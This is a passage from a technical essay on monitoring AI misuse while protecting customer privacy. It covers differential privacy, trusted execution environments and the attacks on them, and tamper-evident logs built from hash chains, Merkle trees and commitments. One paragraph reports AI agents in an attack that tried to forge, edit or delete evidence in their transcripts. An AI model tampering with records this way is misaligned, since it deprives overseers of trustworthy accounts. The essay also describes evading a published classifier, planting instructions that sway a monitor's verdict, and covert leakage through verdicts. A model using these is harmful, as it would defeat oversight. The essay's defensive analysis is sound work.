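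SHIP analyses only a sample of large datasets, which is a problem when looking for misuse. Chen and colleagues analysed a random 2% of WildChat, partly to reduce the cost. Sampling also improves privacy, because most people's data isn't used. With a 2% sample, SHIP can analyse the sampled conversations with an epsilon of about 4.5 and still guarantee an epsilon of 1 overall. But a 2% sample has about a two-thirds chance of missing every conversation in a 20-conversation campaign.

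SHIP also loses long sequences. When Chen and colleagues asked about the order of topics in each conversation, the published results left out the longer sequences, even at an epsilon of 10, because each one is rare even though its topics may be common. A conversation that moves from a software weakness to remote access to avoiding detection would probably be left out for the same reason.

Urania and SHIP are therefore better suited to studying common uses of a model than to finding misuse. A provider that already knows which kinds of misuse to look for would do better with the fixed list of categories, which can be written without using any of the privacy budget and needs no clustering.

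### Protecting only the innocent

Kearns and colleagues avoid the detection limit by giving the privacy guarantee only to some people. Their example is an agency that searches phone records for terrorists, where the private data is who contacts whom. Each person is either targeted or protected. The agency can find out which only by investigating them, and it lacks the resources to investigate everyone.

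Their definition resembles ordinary DP but compares two networks that differ only in the contacts of one protected person. Changing those contacts can have only a limited effect on the list of targets the agency finds. The definition doesn't protect contacts between two targets or the fact that someone is a target.

The search begins with a known target. The agency investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, and continues until it has found the whole connected group. This stage needs no noise, because the agency finds the same group whatever contacts the protected people have.

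To find a separate group, the agency scores everyone else by how closely they are connected to the known targets, for example by counting shared contacts. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates people from the highest noisy score down until it finds another target. Only these jumps between groups add to the privacy loss. The total epsilon for finding k groups is k − 1 times the epsilon of one jump, however many people the agency investigates.

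Kearns and colleagues tested the search with simulated targets on a network of 235,710 film actors, who were linked if they had appeared in a film together. Each jump had an epsilon of 0.05. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as a search without noise, and the risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17. When the targets were in many small groups, both searches found only a few.

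To apply this to AI misuse, a provider could treat accounts as people, and shared payment methods or network addresses as contacts. The method would suit the reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found well if those accounts were linked to each other. The list of banned accounts would then reveal little about the connections of an innocent customer who shared a network address with a banned account.

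A hundred unrelated misusers would be much harder to find. They would form 100 groups, and the 99 jumps between them would have a total epsilon of 4.95, a risk multiplier of about 141. The provider would also have little reason to investigate one unconnected account before another, so it might have to investigate most of its users.

Other assumptions of the method fit AI misuse poorly. It treats being a target as a fixed fact, separate from the private data. But whether an account is misusing a model depends on its prompts, which are the data the provider is trying to protect, and can change if somebody steals the account's password. The method also assumes that an investigation gives the right answer. Reviewers who mistake an administrator for an intruder would put an innocent person on the published list, and the guarantee doesn't hide the status of people on that list.

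Investigations must also be secret, because the choice of whom to investigate can reveal private connections. Kearns and colleagues say their model doesn't fit cases where investigators interview a person's family or coworkers. In the customer-held systems described earlier, the customer's staff receive the alert and may question the employee, so the secrecy assumption fails too.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that even secret investigations intrude on the innocent people investigated. They describe a trade-off in which more noise gives better protection against anyone who sees the results but makes the agency investigate more innocent people. A provider that stores text for 30 days could accept that trade-off for its consumer accounts. A hospital with ZDR probably would not, since it chose ZDR so that nobody at the provider would read its conversations.

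## Analysing content on hardware the provider cannot look into

A hospital may not mind software searching its conversations for misuse, as long as nobody at the provider can read them. But while software analyses encrypted text, a readable version is in the machine's memory, where an administrator can normally copy it. Some processors are designed to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. A provider could use a TEE to search the full text of a month's conversations and learn only whether it contained misuse. Google already analyses private text in TEEs to study how people use an app, but no AI company appears to have announced a misuse monitor that works this way.

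### TEEs and remote attestation

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that with a TEE, a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that it withholds from the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a server into virtual machines. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, and Intel's version, TDX, both protect a whole virtual machine.

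The customer also needs to know which program is running in the TEE, because a TEE would also run a program that copied every prompt to a disk. Remote attestation provides this information. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it starts and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If they match, it encrypts the data so that only that TEE can decrypt it. Somebody still has to read the program's code to find out what it does with the data.

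### How Google studies transcripts it can't read

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system that Google uses with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Google wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading the transcripts. Only users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" take part. The system works in five steps:

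1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a TEE. The phone checks the service's attestation and confirms that its software appears in a public log that nobody can secretly alter.
2. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which names the programs that may process the transcript, their privacy settings and how many times they may use it. The policy also has to be in the public log, so Google can't quietly give one user a weaker policy than everyone else.
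3. Google stores the encrypted transcript and later passes it to a program in another TEE. The key service releases the decryption key only if that program's attestation matches the policy.
4. Inside the TEE, a small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, assigns the transcript to a topic. The program processes one upload at a time and resets the model in between.
5. Another program counts the transcripts on each topic and adds noise for differential privacy (DP). Google receives only the noisy totals.

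The phone only has to check the key service, which then checks all the other programs. Outsiders can build the programs from their published source code and compare the hashes with those in the log. They should also check what the privacy guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage give an epsilon of 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload separately. The two descriptions agree only if each phone contributes one upload.

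### Adapting the system to find misuse

The hypothetical provider could build a misuse monitor from the same parts. In place of the phone, the customer's software would check the key service, encrypt each conversation and attach a policy that names the monitor. The provider would store the encrypted text for 30 days. The monitor would read an account's conversations together and release only a category and a severity, such as "cyber misuse, level three". It couldn't add DP noise to this verdict, because the noise would hide any single account.

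| Component | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Key service that releases keys only to programs named in a policy | In use at Google |
| Language model that reads private text in a TEE, with only noisy totals released | In use at Google |
| AI models that answer users' requests on hardware with attestation | In use at Apple, Meta and Google |
| Monitor that reads related conversations and gives the provider only a category and severity | In testing at OpenAI, which hasn't said whether it uses TEEs |
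| The same monitor in a TEE, under a policy that customers can check | Proposal |

The monitor's TEE would protect only the stored text. The main model also receives the prompt, and if it runs on an ordinary server, the provider could copy the prompt there. Customers would get full protection only if the main model ran in a TEE too.

That requires more powerful hardware than Google's Recorder system, which runs its small model on ordinary processors. The hypothetical provider handles about 20 billion tokens a day. Cheu and colleagues were planning to use Nvidia's H100 graphics processors for models with over 20 billion parameters. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes running large models at scale on similar hardware, using Nvidia processors in Google's data centres. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

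A TEE could also help when an attacker splits an operation among keys stolen from 20 companies. A monitor inside it could compare the text of all 5,000 customers without showing any company another's conversations. But if one model read several customers' text together, a malicious customer could plant instructions that changed the verdict on another customer, which is a good reason for Google's program to avoid mixing uploads. It would be safer for the model to read each conversation separately and extract a few fixed fields, such as the target of an attack, which ordinary code could then check for matches.

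### Why the permitted output matters most

Suppose the monitor chooses among eight categories and four severity levels. With 32 possible verdicts, one verdict can convey the answers to five yes-or-no questions. A program designed to leak an eight-digit patient number would need to convey 27 such answers, so one verdict couldn't reveal the full number. But if the provider could quietly replace the program and run it again on the same text, six verdicts would be enough. If the monitor could write a one-sentence explanation, it could reveal the patient's number, name and illness in a single run.

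The policy therefore has to limit how often a program can use each conversation, as Google's does. Google's key service keeps its usage records in the same database as the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the records to get more runs would also destroy the keys. But a misuse monitor can't use Google's limit unchanged, because it has to reread old conversations alongside new ones. If there are 32 possible verdicts, each can stand for a letter, so a monitor designed to leak data could spell out a patient's full name by issuing one verdict a day for 30 days. At one verdict a week, it could spell only about four letters in that time.

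The policy also has to specify the exact model and its instructions. Google lets its analysts change the model's prompt often, because the noise protects each person whatever they ask. Without noise, a provider could change the question from "Is this user planning a cyberattack?" to "Is this employee talking to a journalist?" and still receive an answer labelled "cyber misuse".

If the provider published everything, attackers could download the classifier and practise evading it until their requests scored low. The provider could instead publish the code that limits the monitor's output, and put only a hash of the classifier in the public log. Customers could then see when the classifier changed, but they would need an auditor to test what it flags. Even if the auditor missed something, the published code would limit how much a bad classifier could leak.

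### What Apple, Meta and Google let out

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers, originally built on Apple's own chips, that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and inspect a machine. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave. Apple is concerned that on an ordinary service, an update could start logging sensitive data without anyone outside noticing, or a machine that distributes traffic could record thousands of requests while somebody was fixing a fault. Apple says in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that it has published source code, including the program that filters outgoing logs. It also pays researchers who find ways for data to leak by accident.

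Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* covers structured and unstructured logs, remote diagnostics and performance counters. Unstructured logs are the riskiest of these, because a free-form error message can include text from the prompt that caused the error. Meta has promised to publish its program images so that researchers can report logs they think could leak user data, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025).

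Google's *Private AI Compute*, which describes the company's own service for Pixel phones, says that data stays accessible to the user and no one else, "not even Google". That promise would rule out logs containing prompts, but not error counts or response times.

All three companies also hide who sent a request, which makes it harder to deal with abuse. Each sends traffic through relays that conceal the user's network address. InfoQ (2025) reports that outside companies operate Google's relays. Apple's phones attach a single-use credential that shows a request is authorised without identifying the sender, and Meta also uses anonymous credentials. These credentials can keep out unauthorised software, but the operator can't use them to build a history of one person's requests.

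A service can still check each request inside the TEE and block the response without telling anyone. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's system, including an "Output Guard" language model that presumably checks summaries before users receive them. Misuse spread over several requests is a bigger concern for chatbots than for message summaries, and PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta now runs an AI chat on the same system.

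*Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) proposes an open standard that would hide both the text and the user's identity from everyone involved in running a model. A provider that adopted it could refuse a harmful request but couldn't suspend the account behind it. Most business customers don't need to be anonymous, since they have contracts and pay invoices, so a monitor can hide their text and keep the account number.

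Meta has built one safety feature, Scam Alert, that uses similar hardware, but only to produce totals. The feature classifies messages on the user's phone. Meta processes the number of warnings and users' responses to them in a confidential computing environment, and WhatsApp receives the totals with differential privacy noise added. Meta can see from these totals whether the feature works, but not who is sending the scams.

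### Trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and updates

In the talk mentioned earlier, Tetali argues that TEEs and related tools can support strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default", and names several problems that anyone building such a monitor would have to solve.

One design choice is where to draw the trust boundary, that is, which components can read the text. Cloudflare currently decrypts requests to some of OpenAI's regional addresses, so text on its way to a trusted execution environment would need a second layer of encryption that Cloudflare couldn't remove. Apple's machines for distributing traffic are outside the boundary and don't have the decryption keys. A smaller boundary leaves less code to check but makes the service harder to run, because engineers can't log into a failing machine to see what went wrong.

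Appeals are difficult because the provider knows only a flag's category and severity. The full explanation could go only to the customer, as in OpenAI's design, in this case encrypted with the customer's key. That would help a hospital contest a mistaken flag, but it would also help a criminal customer avoid future flags.

An incident may raise questions that the policy's writers did not anticipate. Suppose police find the administrator's takeover script on a hacked server and ask which account requested it. The provider could answer from the encrypted text only if the policy already permitted a program that searches for a given script. The provider could add an emergency key that opens everything, but a court could order its use or a corrupt employee could misuse it. Apple rules out such access for its staff even during a severe outage.

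Software updates create a similar problem. Google's policies can list several versions of a program, but they can't include the hash of a classifier that nobody has written yet. The provider therefore couldn't re-scan last month's text with next month's classifier, and re-scanning is one of the main reasons to store the text. A customer could agree in advance to accept any new version that had been in the public log for a week. The customer would then have time to object, as long as somebody was checking the log, but a week is a long wait for an urgent security fix.

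### Deletion by expiring keys

A provider can delete encrypted text by destroying the key, even if copies of the text remain on backup disks. In Google's system, every key has an expiry time, after which the key service erases it from memory. The service also won't decrypt a file for a program whose output would outlast the file, so intermediate results can't accidentally survive the original data. Apple's servers use a simpler version, in which each machine creates new random disk keys whenever it restarts and doesn't save the old ones.

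Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the expiry times, because the key service has no trustworthy clock of its own. It relies on the operator's clock and stores the latest time it has received. If the operator set the clock far back, new keys would already have expired and phones would not upload. Setting it far forward would make the service delete existing keys early. The operator therefore has a reason to keep the clock accurate while it wants new data. But an operator that no longer needed uploads to that service could presumably stop the clock to keep the old keys from expiring, perhaps because a court had ordered it to preserve everything. Even then, only the programs named in the policy could read the text.

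### Leaks through timing and memory use

An operator can learn something about a TEE's data without reading its memory. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through the length of encrypted data, the time programs take or the pattern of their memory accesses. TDXRay, a research tool, traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says the techniques are already known and fall outside the protection it promises for SEV-SNP.

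A misuse monitor could easily reveal information about conversations through timing. If it used the two checks described earlier, with the slower one running only on suspicious text, the operator could measure how long each conversation took to process and tell which ones the first check had flagged. Processing conversations in large batches and releasing all the verdicts at a fixed time could hide this, but would delay alerts.

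### Physical and software attacks

Researchers have broken the main protections of trusted execution environments (TEEs) several times since autumn 2025. Some of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A $50 interposer, on older DDR4 memory | Interfere with protected memory |
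| TEE.fail (October 2025) | An interposer, on current DDR5 memory | Infer protected data and defeat attestation, including Nvidia's |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software and a $159 interposer | On Intel TDX, read protected memory and forge attestation |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card | On AMD, read and change protected memory and forge attestation |
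| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | On AMD, recover secrets such as a disk-encryption key |

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited the fact that these processors can't detect when encrypted memory is out of date. Their interposer makes the memory module silently discard a write, so the processor reads the old data as if it were new. They used this to replace the recorded hash of a virtual machine they controlled with the hash of a trusted one. A dishonest provider could use the same method to pass off a program that copies every prompt as the approved monitor. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to change protected data on an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read it.

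*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require opening the server. When the machine starts, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers redirected those writes to a graphics card, which left part of the real table empty and let the hypervisor change the table's protections. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers tested only one processor, but AI servers usually contain the graphics cards such an attack needs.

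A genuine machine can also pass attestation while the data goes to a different one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research showing that an attacker can divert a connection so that the user's device checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. None of the seven tested methods of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems.

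The chip makers treat software attacks as flaws to fix, but mostly treat physical ones as out of scope. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August and planned to give server makers further firmware in November and December. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released what it calls "defense-in-depth" fixes for another physical attack, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

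Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when the threat is a hacker in another country, but less so when customers of a misuse monitor want protection from the provider, which may own the building that houses the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point to rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access. A provider that rents its servers from an independent cloud company would need that company's help to install an interposer, so its promise is more believable than that of a provider with its own data centres.

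The customer also has to trust the chip maker, which could sign a false attestation. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the service's operator are independent and don't collude. This is plausible for Google's use of AMD chips, but not for Apple's original system, where Apple is both manufacturer and operator. On Google Cloud, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent companies for the components that could be used to steal data, so forging one company's report wouldn't be enough. Apple also keeps a permanent public record of the hardware in use, which should make it harder to add an unapproved machine unnoticed.

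Operators can also check servers for tampering and limit what an attacker gains from compromising one. Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers arrive. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the machine that chooses the group doesn't know whose request it is. An attacker with one compromised server would therefore get only a small share of requests, without knowing whose they are. Monitoring for misuse would remove some of this protection, because the monitor has to bring one account's conversations together.

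A well-designed system can still have mistakes in its code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports on 28 issues in Meta's system. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight that the auditors rated as minor. Customers should therefore ask for an independent audit of the software as well as an attestation.

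Google has started to rely less on the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their data so that the server can add it up without decrypting any individual's contribution. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to unlock the total, which has DP noise added to it. If an attacker broke into the TEE, the individual data would still be encrypted. Google planned to use the method to measure how well the safety classifiers on Android phones work. The method could also combine misuse counts from the hypothetical provider's 5,000 customers without anyone handling the exact figures. It can't replace a TEE for a monitor that reads conversations, because it only adds numbers.

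## Making a content-free log tamper-evident

Special hardware can limit what a provider reads, but it doesn't stop the provider from changing its own log afterwards. Suppose the administrator's takeover script turns up in a break-in at another company. The provider's log contains the label "cyber misuse, band three of four" for the request for the script, and nobody acted on it. An embarrassed employee might change the three to a one, or an intruder might delete the entries for a stolen key.

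AI agents have tried to tamper with records too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, into an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

A log is tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can detect changes to its entries. No log is tamper-proof, because whoever controls the disk can overwrite it. The standard methods for detecting changes all work on hashes, so the log doesn't have to contain any prompts or responses.

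### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the administrator's label from band three to band one, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An auditor can find the mismatch by recomputing every hash in order. Deleting an entry or swapping two also breaks the chain.

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the chain unless it is the last entry, whose hash no later entry contains. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* with a prototype log for AI agents. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the hash chain exposed the change at every position except the last.

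A bigger weakness is that someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. A month of the hypothetical provider's log contains 300 million entries of 300 bytes each, or 90 gigabytes, which a single processor could rehash in minutes. The new chain would pass every check unless the auditor already had a hash from the old one.

### Keys that the software replaces and erases

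In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a way to protect older entries even if an attacker steals the current key, a property called forward security. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain in 1999. The logging software computes a tag for each entry from the entry and a secret key, K. It then replaces the key with its hash, H(K), and erases K. Someone who breaks in at noon can steal the current key but can't reverse the hash to recover the morning's keys, so any morning entry they changed would have the wrong tag.

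An auditor who has the first key can compute all the others and check every tag. But that auditor could also forge entries, and so could a provider that secretly kept the first key. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chatbot transcripts, mentions a later scheme, Logcrypt, that lets outsiders check the log themselves.

Forward security doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, since the intruder can compute every later key. The intruder can also cut off the end of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting this requires a copy stored elsewhere.

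### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain against the day's final hash, an auditor needs a hash from every later entry, which could total 320 megabytes. A Merkle tree requires far less data. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single top hash remains. Changing any entry changes the top hash.

Suppose a tree has four entries, A, B, C and D. An auditor who has C and the top hash needs only two more hashes to check that C is in the tree, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, joins the result with D's hash, and hashes the pair. The auditor then joins that hash with the joint hash of A and B, hashes the pair again, and checks that the result matches the top hash.

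Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. A tree with 23 levels holds about 8.4 million entries and one with 24 holds about 16.8 million, so the provider's 10 million daily entries need 24 levels. A proof for one entry contains 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to use such trees efficiently for logs that keep growing.

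With a Merkle tree, a provider can prove to a hospital that the hospital's request is in the log without showing it any other customer's entry. The proof includes the hash of a neighbouring entry, which may belong to another customer. If that entry were predictable and its hash were a plain one, the hospital could guess the entry's contents and check each guess against the hash.

### Publishing the top hash

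A dishonest provider could still keep two logs, one for the customer with the administrator's request in band three and one for a regulator with the same request in band one. Both logs would have valid hash chains and Merkle trees, so the customer and the regulator would discover the difference only by comparing top hashes. They can do this easily if the provider has to post its top hash publicly.

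The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013. It keeps public logs of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A bank can search the logs for certificates that somebody has wrongly obtained in its name.

As the log grows, its top hash changes. The operator can publish a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Outside organisations called witnesses can check these proofs to prevent the operator from showing different logs to different people, according to OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026). A witness remembers the last top hash it approved and signs a new one only if the proof is valid. Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* describes how the company checks and signs proofs for logs of encryption keys. Cloudflare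 also offers a tool that lets anyone repeat its checks.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how often each layer of their system exposed four kinds of tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With a Merkle tree | With published top hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

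The first three rows evidently apply to an attacker who doesn't recompute the remaining hashes. If the attacker does recompute them, only the last column offers protection, because the attacker can't change a hash that other people already have.

Entries remain open to undetected changes until the provider publishes a top hash that covers them. If it publishes one every minute, about 7,000 entries are unprotected at a time. The published hash proves that an entry existed by the time of publication, but not when the event happened. As Brömme points out, a provider gains little credibility by storing the hash in another log that it controls.

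Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their top hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. They estimate that publishing one hash costs about $6.89 on Ethereum and a fifth of a cent on a network built on top of it. At one hash a minute, the hypothetical provider would pay about $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 on the other network.

A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. A provider and its customers already have contracts, so they could name a witness or a timestamping service there instead. EU law presumes that timestamps from officially recognised services are accurate.

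### Commitments and who keeps the random value

A log entry can include a commitment to the text of the prompt and response, which hides the text but lets somebody prove later what it was. If m is the text and r is a long random value, the commitment is

C = H(r, m)

where H is a hash function. The provider chooses a new r for each request, typically 32 bytes long, and stores C in the log.

A commitment is *hiding*, which means that someone who has C but not r can't learn anything about m. Even if told that m is one of two messages, they can't do noticeably better than guessing which. A commitment is also *binding*, which means that nobody can find a different message m′ and a value r′ that produce the same C, so whoever made the commitment can't later claim that the text was something else.

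Plain hashes are already binding. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves this for records that consist of several hashed fields and a signature. For one record to be valid for two different events, at least one field would have to differ between them but have the same hash, and finding two such inputs is infeasible with a modern hash function.

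The hiding property depends on r. The guessing attack on a hospital's patient numbers, described earlier, fails against a commitment because the attacker would have to guess r too.

Anyone who obtains r can test guesses about the text as easily as against a plain hash, so the provider and the customer have to decide who keeps r. Proving what the text was requires both r and the text, and under ZDR only the customer may have the text.

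| Who keeps r | Who can test guesses | Who can later prove what the text was |
|---|---|---|
| Provider only | Provider | Provider, if it gets the text from the customer |
| Customer only | Customer | Customer, if it has kept the text |
| Both | Both | Either, with the text |
| Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

If only the provider keeps r, a court could order it to test a list of suspected prompts, and a wrongly accused customer would need the provider's help to prove its innocence. If only the customer keeps r, the provider can't test guesses, but a guilty customer can claim to have lost r. I expect the second arrangement would be easier to sell to hospitals and banks, since it leaves the provider with the least information. A third party could keep a spare copy of r without receiving the text.

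The provider should compute C itself while the text is in memory, no matter who keeps r. If the customer computed C, a dishonest customer could commit to a question about recipes while asking for a takeover script. After computing C, the provider sends r to the customer and deletes its own copy, though the customer has to trust that it did.

A provider that stores the keyed hash recommended earlier for finding repeated prompts beside the commitment can still test guesses at a prompt using the hash's key, even if only the customer has r. Replacing the key monthly, as suggested earlier, limits this to recent prompts.

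### Does destroying the random value count as erasure?

If a patient exercises her right to erasure, the hospital and provider can destroy every copy of the message m and the random value r used to commit to it. The 32-byte commitment stays in the log, because removing it would look like tampering. Every proof still works, but nobody can recover the text or even confirm a correct guess.

It is uncertain whether the law treats this as erasure. The argument in favour is that the remaining data is indistinguishable from random data and no longer reveals anything about the patient. But somebody may have kept a copy of r, and the rest of the entry may still identify her. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose system can destroy encryption keys for the same purpose, don't claim that doing so is legally sufficient. They say compliance with the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy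 and whether the metadata can be linked to a person.

A provider can strengthen its case by keeping personal metadata out of the permanent log too. It can store the 300-byte entries in an ordinary database and put only a commitment to each entry in the Merkle tree. To erase an entry, it deletes that record, including the keyed hash of the prompt, and the random value used in the commitment. Only the 32-byte commitment remains, and it reveals nothing about the patient.

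The random values also have to be independent. Agent Flight Recorder derives a separate encryption key for each event from one key for the whole batch, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to only three events out of a thousand. But deleting one event's key doesn't make that event unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. If a provider generated its values of r this way, it would have to erase a whole batch to erase one patient's entry.

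A dishonest provider could also use erasure to hide evidence. If somebody destroyed the random value for the administrator's request, an auditor would find a commitment that nobody could open and no record of why. The provider should therefore add a new entry for each erasure, with the date and the reason but no personal data. Many erasures just after a break-in would then at least look suspicious.

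### Costs and measured overheads

The hypothetical provider can easily afford the storage.

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | 80 gigabytes a day |
| Log entries, without content | 3 gigabytes a day |
| Commitments to the text | 320 megabytes a day |
| Random values, wherever they are kept | 320 megabytes a day |
| Proof that one entry is in the day's log | 768 bytes |

An average customer sends 2,000 requests a day, so keeping its own random values would take up only 64 kilobytes a day.

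Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. At 10 million events a day, that would take about eight minutes of processor time and 5 gigabytes of storage daily. The tests mostly used artificial events. The system also keeps the full text of each event in a separate encrypted store, which a provider with ZDR customers would have to leave out or hand over to those customers.

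Writing entries safely to disk can be much slower than hashing them. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a log of the decisions that a policy filter makes about AI requests. The software handled 27,193 requests a second when it left new records in memory for the operating system to save later, but only about 242 when it waited for the disk to confirm each record.

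The hypothetical provider averages 116 requests a second, so the slower mode could handle the average load but would leave little room for busy periods. Adding parallel workers didn't help in Beshane's tests, because the system writes records one at a time to preserve their order. Confirming records in small groups would probably help, but would add a short delay. The faster mode can lose records in a crash, possibly including the one needed to explain the crash. RuntimeGuard therefore gives the caller a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached the disk.

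Building the Merkle tree adds very little time. RuntimeGuard built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, so 10 million would take about ten seconds.

Such measurements are useful because published designs don't always perform as described. Beshane writes that the prototype released with the first version of RuntimeGuard didn't reproduce the performance claimed in its paper. The second version drops a "dummy" cryptographic proof that the first included.

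*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a third system but reports no measurements. The system would sit between an agent and its tools, block any action that a signed authorisation doesn't allow, and log every decision in a hash chain. Racioppi aims to keep the added delay to at most 5% of a typical tool's running time in at least 95% of calls.

### Missing and false records

All these methods protect an entry only after someone writes it. A provider that never logs the administrator's request, or mislabels it as "recipe", can still publish a log that passes every check.

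The designers of these systems mostly acknowledge this. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a "non-goal", and Beshane warns that an operator can leave out records before signing a batch. Racioppi is more optimistic, arguing that Mandato's log would be complete because the tools would refuse any connection that didn't come through Mandato. This could stop an agent from avoiding the log, but Racioppi concedes that a dishonest operator could still suppress records before the next published timestamp.

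Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an organisation can't show that its records are complete using only those records. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The log would be the same if the claim were true or if the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out. Any check that relies only on the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, so if it confirms the claim when it is true, it also confirms it when it is false. Signatures, hash chains and published top hashes don't help, because an email that never entered the log doesn't affect them.

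Such a claim is easier to disprove. One email from the agent is enough if it appears in the records of the firm's mail server but not in a complete list of approvals.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on real harnesses, the programs that call tools on a model's behalf and record what happens. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

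Records can also be incomplete when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Problems like this left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, but the records still looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor way to find such gaps. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, one of the better AI readers detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

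Comparing the harness's record with a second, independent one worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of the messages between the harness and the model. In a test with comparison rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

That second log contained the full text, which a provider under ZDR can't keep, but the customer can keep the second record instead. When the provider answers a request, it can return a signed receipt that contains the commitment C. The customer checks the receipt against its own text and r, and later asks for proof that the entry is in the published log. An average customer could check all 2,000 of its daily requests by downloading about 1.5 megabytes of proofs. If an entry were missing, the customer could use the receipt to prove that the provider had left it out.

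This should work without sharing any text, because the two sides handle exactly the same data. In Dai and colleagues' test, the model company's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' log byte for byte. Comparing the messages with a harness's own record is harder, since harnesses reformat what they save.

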